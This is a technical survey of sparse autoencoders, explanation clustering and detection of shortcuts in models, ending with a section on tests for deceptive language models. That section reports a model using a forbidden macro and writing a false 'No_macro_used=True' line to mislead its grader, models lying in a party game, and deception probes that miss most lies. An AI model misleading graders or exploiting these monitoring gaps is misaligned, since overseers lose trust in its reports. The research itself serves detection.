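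Larger dictionaries can change the axes in two ways. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one, for example when "punctuation mark" becomes "comma", "full stop" and "question mark". In feature composition, one latent combines independent concepts, such as "red" and "triangle". Training encourages both because they let the SAE describe an input with fewer active latents.

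### The same shapes in two dictionaries

Leask and colleagues illustrate composition with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one has nine, one for each combination. The Jaccard similarities between shapes are then:

| Inputs | Six separate latents | Nine combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square and blue circle | 1/3 | 0 |
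| Blue square and red square | 1/3 | 0 |
| Blue square and red circle | 0 | 0 |

In the first dictionary, the blue square activates "blue" and "square" and the blue circle activates "blue" and "circle", so they share one of three latents. In the second dictionary, the same two inputs each activate a single latent and share none.

This can hide a shortcut based on colour. Suppose blue shapes appear in 6 percentage points more of one model's answers than of another's, spread evenly over three shapes. The "blue" latent differs by 6 points, but each latent that combines blue with a shape differs by only 2. Jiang and colleagues considered only differences above 3 points when they compared chatbots. That threshold would include the "blue" difference and exclude the other three.

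The directions of the latents can preserve some of the lost similarity. If the colour and shape directions are all equal in length and at right angles to one another, and each combined latent points along the sum of its two parts, the latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. An analyst could therefore compare the reconstructed activations instead of the lists of active latents, but would lose the readable coordinates.

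### Same data, different seeds

Even two SAEs of the same size can have different axes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They did this once for the encoder and once for the decoder, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

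Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these had clear, accurate descriptions, so a good description doesn't show that a latent would appear in another SAE.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents for each token. However, they measure consistency as the average cosine similarity between matched latents, not the share of latents above a cut-off. If 60% of latents had perfect matches and the rest had matches with similarity 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would count as shared.

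They also give conditions under which a dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its latents. One is the spark condition, which requires that two different sets of activations, each with at most k nonzero entries, never rebuild the same vector. The earlier three-latent dictionary, which could rebuild (3, 4) in two ways, meets this condition for k = 1 but violates it for k = 2. The theorem also requires perfect reconstruction and sufficiently varied data. In a small artificial test with 16 true features, TopK SAEs nearly recovered the true directions, with an average similarity of 0.97. Real SAEs leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem does not guarantee that their dictionaries are unique.

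In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%.

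The unstable latents mattered less for reconstructing the activations and predicting the next token. As a group, they also covered much the same region of activation space in every run. For example, one SAE might describe a plane with latents pointing north and east, while another might describe the same plane with latents pointing northeast and southeast.

The unstable latents may still be important in a search for shortcuts. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they more often responded to surface features such as punctuation or parts of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. A shortcut that relies on a rare piece of text could therefore have an axis in one SAE but not in another.

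In the same setting, the unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Good reconstruction is not a reliable sign of stability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of the latents met a strict test for a match. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

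### Latents that miss similar texts

A latent labelled "harmful request" may be active only on harmful requests but still miss many of them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens. For each latent, they showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated it and asked for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

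For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. If misses are independent, a latent with a sensitivity of 0.86 has a 0.86² ≈ 0.74 probability of being active in both of two texts that contain its concept.

Some latents did much worse than the averages. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. Flaws in the generated texts don't obviously explain this. In a blind test, human judges rated 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from texts that activated the latent, compared with 83% for texts that really did activate it. But the researchers had to exclude rare latents and those that needed a long context, which left out 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs. The results therefore provide little evidence about axes for rare strategies.

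One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE with 300 latents, one of which was active on "she", "girl" and female names, for a model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the counterpart of that latent was not active on "Lily", which had its own latent. A story about Lily and one about Sue would therefore look less alike in the larger dictionary.

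### Comparison with random dictionaries

If the usual tests show that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, a dictionary with random parts should do much worse on them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tries three such baselines. One fixes the decoder's directions at random values, another fixes the encoder at random values, and the third lets each decoder direction change but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

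| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third baseline is only partly random. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, which leaves plenty of room for learning. The stricter baselines did clearly worse on some tests, explaining about 60% of the variance in the activations, against 79% for the third baseline and 85% for the trained SAE. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

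Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, while TopK recovered 43%. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of current tests rather than a verdict against SAEs. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that an axis corresponds to something the model uses.

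### Problems among the most active latents

Averages over a whole dictionary give every latent equal weight, although a few contribute far more to each vector than the rest. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and ranked latents by dominance, their average share of the total activation. They had a language model describe each latent, then rank three texts by how strongly each would activate it. Guessing would give the exact order about 17% of the time. The model got it right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the others. This difference is small, and about a third of the SAEs did not show it.

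In the median SAE, the dominant latents also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with theirs) as the average latent. Near-duplicates are often active on different inputs. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on definite articles ("the") and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions had a similarity of 0.74, but they were active on the same token only 7 times, out of 316 and 57 activations respectively. Adding either direction to the model's activations had a similar effect on its output.

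Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. When explanations are compared latent by latent, the two latents count as unrelated coordinates even though they do much the same thing in the model. Merging them would lose the difference between the contexts in which they are active.

### Useful without being canonical

Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs can still be useful without canonical latents, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard a dictionary as one practical way of dividing up the activations. This approach works well for finding hypotheses because every text in an analysis goes through the same SAE, so each coordinate always refers to the same latent. If a cluster suggests a shortcut, the analyst can test it directly on the model, as Jiang and colleagues did with the phrase "I hope it is correct".

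The reply is weaker when the conclusion depends on the dictionary. For example, the number of clusters may reflect how finely the SAE divides a concept, and a search may find nothing because the dictionary lacks the relevant latent. Researchers have tried several ways to make the coordinates more dependable.

**Nested dictionaries.** Bussmann and colleagues train several sizes at once in a Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. The first m₁ latents must rebuild the activations on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The main part of the loss is

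L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. If the general latent for female words ignored "Lily", the smaller dictionaries would rebuild that word badly, because the special latent for "Lily" comes later. This reduces absorption and composition at a small cost in reconstruction. An analyst can also use the early latents for a coarse comparison and the full dictionary for a finer one.

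*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents appear in every training run. Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs also falls as the dictionary grows.

**Pooling several runs.** Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE of the original size from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. But selecting for stability could remove rare latents tied to surface features, which a search for shortcuts may need.

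An ordinary encoder calculates all activations in a single step, which can give poor values. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the best sparse activations for each input before every dictionary update. Across two image models and two language models, matched latents from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.84. That was only 1.9% better than the strongest of six other methods, but the activations themselves were 13.3% more consistent. The method takes more computation, and the paper tests it only on small models.

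More consistent axes can also be narrower. An ordinary SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while the more reproducible dictionary had several, for details such as bottle necks and bubbles. Two beer pictures could therefore share fewer latents than they would in the ordinary SAE.

One can also combine latents with similar directions into a single coordinate. Choi and colleagues clustered the latents of an image model and checked whether other training runs had clusters of similar relative size. The rank correlation was 0.95 for their method and 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs. With about 192 latents per cluster, the cluster centres were as reproducible across runs as they were when a single dictionary was clustered repeatedly. With about three, agreement fell to 0.88 of that level, so the finer coordinates were less stable.

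Grouping also requires choosing which similarities to keep. If an analyst groups the nine combined latents by colour, inputs showing a blue square and a blue circle become identical, whereas grouping by shape leaves the two inputs with nothing in common. Replacing each latent with its parts, as a meta-SAE does, would restore the similarity of 1/3, but only if the meta-SAE finds "blue", "square" and "circle".

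An analyst can also repeat the whole analysis using dictionaries trained with other seeds and sizes. The latents will differ, but the inputs stay the same, so the analyst can check whether the same texts or images are still grouped together. A group that appears with only one dictionary could be an artifact of that dictionary or reflect a rare strategy that the others missed, and finding out which requires a test on the model.

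## How loss of detail hides a strategy

φ can erase the difference between two strategies in several ways. The dictionary may lack the relevant latent, or φ may sum a "blue" channel over all positions, which can give the same vector to an aeroplane picture recognised by its padding and one recognised by its sky. Neither a clustering algorithm nor a person looking at a plot of the vectors can then separate the two pictures.

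### The data-processing inequality

Information theory states this more generally. Let S be the strategy the model used on an input, and E the explanation. The mutual information I(S; E) measures how much E reduces the uncertainty about S, in bits. The data-processing inequality is

I(S; φ(E)) ≤ I(S; E).

No calculation on an explanation can add information about the strategy. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that this holds for every function and, in an appropriate sense, for randomised processing too. A function that only renames values one to one loses no information.

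If four strategies are equally common and the explanations identify each of them perfectly, I(S; E) is 2 bits, enough to choose one of four. If φ merges two of the strategies, half of the inputs could equally have come from either one. Each of those inputs loses 1 bit, so the average falls to 1.5 bits.

However, a low average loss of information can hide the loss of a rare strategy. If a model uses a shortcut on 5 inputs in 10,000, knowing whether it used the shortcut provides only about 0.006 bits of information per input. A map can therefore preserve almost all the information about common strategies and lose the shortcut completely.

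The inequality assumes that nothing else enters the analysis. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) states that processing leaves you with less information "in the absence of additional information sources". An analyst who kept the original pictures and heatmaps has such a source. The same reasoning applies one step earlier, because a heatmap is itself a summary of the model's computation. When heatmaps for Achtibat and colleagues' age classifier highlighted the eyes of three people for three different reasons, much of the detail was missing before any φ was applied.

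### Why a coarser map can still help

An observer with limited computing power may be unable to use information that is present in the data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted text. An observer with unlimited computing power could recover the original, so both versions contain the same information about any label. But the original is far more useful to a person or a learning algorithm. Decryption therefore increases the information that a limited observer can use, even though it adds none in the sense of the data processing inequality.

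A clustering algorithm with a few hundred heatmaps is also limited in what it can detect. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that shrinking the heatmaps speeds up SpRAy's analysis and gives "more robust results", though it is not strictly necessary.

Suppose each heatmap has 100×100 pixels with independent random noise (standard deviation 1), and a tag adds 1 to every pixel in a 10×10 square. We add up the scores in each cell of a grid and calculate the squared Euclidean distance between two heatmaps' cell totals. Without the tag, this distance averages 20,000 at every grid size, but it varies randomly from pair to pair. The tag is easy to detect only if it increases the distance by much more than this random variation.

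| Cell size in pixels | Coordinates | Squared distance added by the tag | Standard deviation from noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 10,000 | 100 | 283 | 0.35 |
| 10×10 | 100 | 10,000 | 2,828 | 3.5 |
| 100×100 | 1 | 10,000 | 28,284 | 0.35 |

The full heatmaps contain the most information, yet the tag is ten times easier to detect on the middle grid. Within a cell, the tag's scores add up while much of the noise cancels out. A single cell for the whole image includes too much noise from elsewhere. The best size depends on the cue, which the analyst doesn't know yet, and on where the grid lines fall. If the tag lies where four cells meet, the ratio on the middle grid drops from 3.5 to 0.9.

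Shrinking remains common. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) reduces brain scans and their heatmaps to 2 mm resolution before applying SpRAy. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), which evaluates explanations of ECG classifiers, removes more detail. It extracts two heartbeats from each recording, resamples them to 500 time steps, scales the positive relevance to a maximum of 1 and discards every value below 0.05.

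The method suppresses background noise and makes the recordings comparable with reference patterns for each disease, but it would be risky in a search for unknown shortcuts. A faint cue with a relevance of 0.04 at each of 200 time steps has a total relevance of 8, yet the cut-off removes all of it and keeps a single spike of 0.06. The method also leaves out negative relevance and wrong predictions, so a shortcut that mainly causes errors would not appear.

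### One token in a long text

Pooling over tokens involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a latent's activation is 8 on one token and 0 on all the others. The mean activation is 0.08 in a 100-token text and 0.004 in a 2,000-token text.

Multiplying a small mean by the length of the text recovers the sum, which is 8 in both cases, but noise can obscure that sum in a long text. If the latent's activation on the other tokens varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the sum varies by 2 in the short text and by about 9 in the long one, so the 8 stands out clearly only in the short text. Signed attributions can also cancel each other, as they do when researchers add up a circuit edge's scores over positions.

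Max pooling keeps the 8 in both texts, but it also keeps every mistake. If the latent fires wrongly on 0.05% of tokens, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false activation in a text of L tokens is

1 − 0.9995ᴸ.

The chance that the latent wrongly flags a text is about 5% for 100 tokens and 63% for 2,000. Among 10,000 texts of 2,000 tokens, 10 of which contain the strategy, it would wrongly flag roughly 6,300.

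Requiring two active tokens lowers false alarms to about 0.1% of short texts and 26% of long ones, but it misses a strategy that shows up on only one token. A higher activation threshold works only if false activations are weaker than real ones. The analyst can also divide the long text into 20 pieces of 100 tokens and give each its own vector. The mean in the relevant piece is then 0.08 again. On average, one piece per text still contains a false activation, but the analyst knows which 100 tokens to read.

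### Five inputs in ten thousand

Clustering can miss a rare strategy even when the map gives it its own region of the shared space. Suppose 5 of 10,000 inputs share a strategy, and their vectors are closer to one another than to anything else. If a nearest-neighbour graph links each input to its 10 nearest neighbours, each of the five has only four others in its group to link to, so at least 6 of its 10 links lead outside. SpRAy's rule of k = log(n) gives about 9 neighbours, so at least 5 of each one's 9 links would lead outside.

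These links affect the eigenvectors SpRAy uses. If a vector v has a 1 for each of the five inputs and a 0 for all others, vᵀLv counts the links that leave the group, which number at least 30. Dividing by the squared length of v, which is 5, gives at least 6. For a group of 2,000 inputs with 200 outgoing links, the same calculation gives 0.1. The leading eigenvectors minimize this value, so they tend to describe the large group first.

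Using only four neighbours would let the five inputs form a separate group, but could break large groups into pieces. Maier, Hein and von Luxburg (2009), in *Optimal construction of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters*, proved bounds on the probability of identifying clusters correctly, and found that the best number of neighbours, k, grows roughly in proportion to n rather than log(n). With k at 1% of 10,000, at least 96 of each rare input's 100 links would lead outside the group of five, so a setting that suits large clusters can hide small ones.

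A mutual graph links two inputs only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. This should help keep the five inputs separate, because most other inputs have closer neighbours of their own. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) confirms that mutual graphs tend not to connect regions of different density. But spectral clustering then treats every disconnected piece as a cluster, even if it was disconnected by accident, and the tutorial gives no firm rule for choosing k.

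There may also be a computational limit on finding small clusters. In the stochastic block model, a standard model of graph clustering, two inputs are linked with probability p if they belong to the same group and with a lower probability q if they don't. According to *Recovering Unbalanced Communities in the Stochastic Block Model* (2022), if a widely used conjecture about hidden cliques holds, efficient algorithms can recover only clusters whose size is at least on the order of √n, where n is the number of inputs (for 10,000 inputs, √n is 100).

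This figure is only a rough guide because it leaves out a factor that depends on p and q, and because graphs of explanations are not random in this way. *Scalable and Robust Community Detection with Randomized Sketching* (2018) describes results for much smaller clusters when links between groups are sparse or other special conditions hold. A map that separates strategies cleanly therefore makes it possible to recover smaller groups.

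One remedy is to find the large clusters, remove them and search the rest, as *Breaking the Small Cluster Barrier of Graph Clustering* (2013) proposes. If this removes 9,500 of the 10,000 inputs, log(n) falls to about 6, and as few as 2 of each rare input's 6 links need to lead outside. But this fails if the five inputs are removed along with a large cluster.

### SpRAy with ten images per group

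Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested SpRAy on small groups whose correct labels they knew. They trained image classifiers on five datasets, each with a misleading cue:

| Dataset | Intended evidence | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of a watermark |
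| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital |
| Follicles | Cell layers around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

For the first four, they made two versions with 1,000 images each, 500 per class. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98% of each class, leaving 10 exceptions per class. In the asymmetric version, one class had 10 exceptions and the other was evenly split. They used the 1,507 follicle images unchanged, and the smallest group made up about 8% of them.

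The classifiers learned the shortcuts. On symmetric Squares, accuracy was 97.5% on validation images with the same imbalance but 51.1% on a test set with equal groups.

SpRAy then had to separate the exceptions from the other images. The table shows how many images it placed in each group of exceptions and how many of these belonged there. Each group had 10 true members.

| Dataset version | Images in SpRAy's group | Correct |
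|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, class A | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric, class B | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric, class A | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric, class B | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, class B | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 11 | 9 |

For class A of symmetric Camelyon17, asymmetric Smiling and both versions of Blond, Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels at all.

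In a group of 10 among 500, each member's log(500) ≈ 6 nearest-neighbour links can all stay inside the group, so rarity alone did not make the task impossible. Rarity was also not the only difficulty, since in the evenly split class of asymmetric Camelyon17, only 71% and 65% of the images in SpRAy's two groups belonged there. Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy works reliably only for simple cues that are clearly separated in the explanations. The watermark was hard partly because it appeared in every image and varied only in opacity.

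These results also took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, possibly because the groups differed so much in size. The researchers instead plotted the spectral embeddings and outlined the clusters by hand in ViRelAy. They knew which cue to look for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could repeat their results.

The network layer used for the explanations had the strongest effect on label quality. For Squares, a middle layer separated bright and dark backgrounds better than a late one, while later layers usually worked best for the other datasets. Clear heatmaps did not necessarily lead to good clusters, and some less readable ones did. Cluster quality seemed to depend on whether the heatmaps were consistent within a group and different between groups.

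SpRAy also found cues that nobody had planted. It grouped some Camelyon17 images by a black bar that occurred in only one class, and some Blond images by background colour. Both could be real shortcuts, but there were no labels to test this. A search can therefore miss the strategy under study when another pattern stands out more.

### Correcting models with imperfect groups

Errors in the groups matter if developers use the groups to repair a model. Delzer and Bender tested four correction methods that need group labels. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers from every group, and Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses. P-ClArC removes the cue's direction from the model's activations, while RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction during further training.

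The next table averages the results over the five dataset versions with usable SpRAy labels. Each result is the model's mean accuracy across the four groups. Without correction, the average was 63.7%.

| Method | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |

So imperfect groups still helped on average, although that average excludes the four versions where SpRAy failed. Individual results varied much more. On Follicles, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy labels. SpRAy labels gave the better result in 5 of the 20 comparisons. Delzer and Bender attribute these fluctuations mostly to the validation sets, which usually contained only two images per rare group, too few to choose the best model reliably.

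A fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, needs no group labels. It alters images until the classifier changes its decision, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data. It averaged 85.0% on the same five versions, using a model trained on balanced data as the teacher in place of a human expert.

### Averaging over models

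Some researchers average explanations over several models instead of over inputs, because models trained on the same data can rely on different variables. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, compare this with combining the models' predictions first and explaining the combined model:

(1/B) Σ ψ(f_b) versus ψ((1/B) Σ f_b).

Here f_b is one of B models and ψ measures the importance of a variable. One such measure, LOCO, is how much the model's prediction error increases without the variable.

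Suppose the lowest possible squared error is 5 with a variable and 15 without it, so the variable's true importance is 10. Two models that use the variable each have an error of 9, because one always predicts 2 too high and the other 2 too low. If their versions without the variable reach the lowest possible error of 15, each model gives an importance of 15 − 9 = 6, and averaging the two importances also gives 6. Averaging the predictions instead cancels the two mistakes, which lowers the error to 5 and gives the correct importance of 10.

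Averaging the scores reduces random variation but not this kind of bias. In tests with artificial data, explaining the combined model gave more accurate LOCO scores than averaging did. Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people. The combined model gave clearer evidence for two proteins related to insulin, whose averaged scores were hard to distinguish from zero. But the two approaches differed little for conditional feature importance, which replaces a variable's values instead of retraining the model.

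The study's aim is to learn about the data, not to check a particular model for shortcuts. If one model in ten relies on a source tag, combining all ten dilutes its influence, so an audit of that model has to explain it individually. The study doesn't measure what is lost by averaging over inputs, but it shows that an average of many explanations can be stable and still wrong.

### Planting a strategy

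Analysts can measure the resolution loss by planting a strategy they know and checking whether the search finds it. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) does this without retraining a model, by adding part of one face classifier's output to another's:

f_biased(x) = f_smiling(x) + 0.3 · f_arched eyebrows(x).

If the two outputs are 1 and 2, the biased classifier returns 1.6. The study's analysis showed the dependence on eyebrows, as it should. Changing the factor of 0.3 would show how weak a dependence can become before the method misses it.

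When a search misses a planted strategy, the analyst next needs to find out where it was lost. Adebayo and colleagues first check that the model really relies on the planted cue, then compare its explanations with an ideal one that gives relevance only to the cue. The analyst can repeat this comparison after applying φ. Since the analyst knows which inputs contain the planted strategy, they can also test whether a simple classifier recognises those inputs, first from the full explanations and then from the vectors. If it succeeds only on the full explanations, φ probably removed the relevant detail. If it succeeds on both, the problem is in the clustering.

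The planted strategy should be as rare and as varied in position as the ones the analyst fears. A search that finds a tag that appears in half of all pictures may still miss one that appears in 5 of 10,000. Even if a search finds the planted strategy in all 20 trials, the analyst can be 95% confident only that it detects strategies of that kind more than 86% of the time. That figure doesn't apply to other kinds of strategy, such as a language model deceiving its users, which may leave much less regular traces than a tag.

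### Changing the resolution and going back

Repeating the search at several resolutions, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with SpRAy's grid, needs no planted strategy. Similar results at every grid size support the groups they found, but every search would miss a cue too small for all of the grids. For texts, one can vary the length of the pieces and compare the mean with the maximum. A group that appears at only one setting may result from the choice of grid or reflect a cue of that size, so it is worth checking the full explanations before discarding the group.

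Returning to the full explanations can also reveal different strategies within one cluster. Lapuschkin and colleagues showed enlarged examples from their horse clusters with unprocessed heatmaps, which made the source tags recognisable.

A few examples per cluster are not enough to rule out a rare strategy. If the strategy accounts for 5% of a large cluster, ten random examples miss it 60% of the time, and an analyst needs 59 for a 95% chance of seeing it. If only 5 of 2,000 members use it, the analyst would have to view about 900 for the same chance. It is more practical to cluster the members again on a finer grid, or to look first at those whose full explanations differ most from the rest.

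Once a cue has a name, researchers can test it on the original data. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, looks at texts that contain the cue but whose correct label differs from the one the cue suggests. If "Swedish" is a shortcut for "negative", the model should mislabel positive reviews more often when they contain the word. Suppose it mislabels 60 of 200 positive reviews with the word (30%) and 100 of 1,000 without it (10%). That difference is far too large to be due to chance. If only five positive reviews contained the word, two errors would be weak evidence, because a 10% error rate would produce two or more about 8% of the time. *UNMASK* uses this test as a filter, then changes the texts to check whether the cue affects the prediction.

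## Tests on deceptive and misaligned language models

A misaligned strategy usually has no fixed form, unlike a watermark, which looks much the same in every picture. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from the training of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview. The task forbade macros (shorthand that expands into longer code). The model used one anyway and put the line No_macro_used=True at the top of its script, apparently to mislead the grader.

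Another answer could mislead the grader with a false test report, and vocabulary vectors would separate the two answers because they might share no words. Comparing topics doesn't help either, because an honest script for the same task has the same topic, so an SAE embedding could place the honest and dishonest scripts close together. The strategy may also occur in only one transcript out of thousands. There it may take up a single line, which averaging over tokens can obscure, or be spread weakly across the whole answer.

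Researchers have few natural examples of such strategies, so most tests use deception that they induced themselves.

### Lies in a party game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on Secret Hitler, a party game in which some players win by hiding which team they belong to. The prompt gives the model an invented record of the game so far and tells it that it leads the Fascist team. The other players then demand that it name its side. A rule forbids lying, but the incoming president can pardon anyone who breaks it. The model will probably lose if it tells the truth but may win by lying.

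All 38 models in the study lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, too few to estimate its rate of lying reliably. Political vocabulary was not necessary for lying, since all six models that played a version with teams called Snails and Slugs also lied at least once.

The researchers then examined a Gemma model with GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal" or "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Among the latents they expected to respond, only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. They also turned more than 100 deception-related latents up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying. The same technique did stop it from mentioning bananas, so it worked for at least some topics.

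Labels describe the texts that activate a latent, so a latent labeled "betrayal" may respond to stories about betrayal and stay inactive when the model itself lies. The researchers chose latents by searching the labels, so they could have missed one that tracked the lies but had a different label. The model may also have treated lying as an ordinary move in a game, in which case the result is weak evidence about deception elsewhere.

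A second experiment did not depend on labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote 149 prompts that gave a model the chance to trade on inside information, and sorted the answers of a Llama 70B model into three groups. "Engagement" meant that the model executed the trade, "helpful" that it found the trade without executing it, and "refusal" covered everything else. They ranked each latent i by

Dᵢ = |mean activation for engagement − mean activation for refusal|.

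In t-SNE plots of the activation vectors, engagement and refusal occupied largely separate areas. This happened with SAEs for both an 8B and a 70B Llama model.

Wording or topic could explain much of this separation. The highest-ranked latents in the 8B model represented quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and trade-execution code. An answer that places an order contains a quantity and a command, while a refusal is more likely to mention the law. The prompts also differed in wording, and a phrase that made the model more willing to trade could also have activated particular latents. The 8B model separated answers that the 70B model had written, which suggests that much of the difference was visible in the text.

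The ranking also has a statistical weakness, because it picks the largest of about 65,000 differences. If the latents varied independently, that difference would typically exceed four standard errors even if the groups did not differ. An illegal trade is also not necessarily a lie, so the experiment separates rule-breaking from rule-following rather than deception from honesty. A stricter test would compare trades and refusals in response to the same prompt and check whether the latents separate them better than the words of the answers do.

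### Deception probes

A linear probe needs no dictionary or labels for latents. It reduces the activations a(t) on each token to one number, and the usual deception probe then averages these numbers over the T tokens of an answer:

S = (1/T) Σₜ (w · a(t) + b)

The shared coordinate space thus has a single dimension, and a brief lie in a long answer is easy to miss.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2025. To find w, they paired each factual statement with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive one. They cut off the end of each statement, for example after "The blue whale is the", so that the probe could not learn whether the finished statement was true. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received.

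The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found an error in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%.

The probe's performance also depends strongly on the kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the standard probe on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. The probe often flagged harmless fiction, and it flagged a truthful answer about the Boeing 737 MAX from a model instructed to protect Boeing's reputation.

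Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings to find out which settings mattered most. The choice of honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of tokens only 0.6%. But the token settings differed in which tokens were averaged, for example the first five or all except the last five, so the comparison doesn't show whether a maximum would have worked better than a mean.

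The researchers also trained probes for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but this is an upper estimate because they chose after seeing the results. In a fairer test on artificial data with known kinds of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best probes in only 8.

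On nine of the ten datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest. Averaging over tokens had therefore kept the information needed to separate the answers, and the standard probe used the wrong direction. However, a probe trained within one dataset can also rely on that dataset's topic or wording, as the latents did in the insider-trading task.

One could represent each answer as a vector of its 16 probe scores and cluster these vectors, but many of the coordinates would be nearly redundant. The scores for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other kinds had an average correlation of about 0.85.

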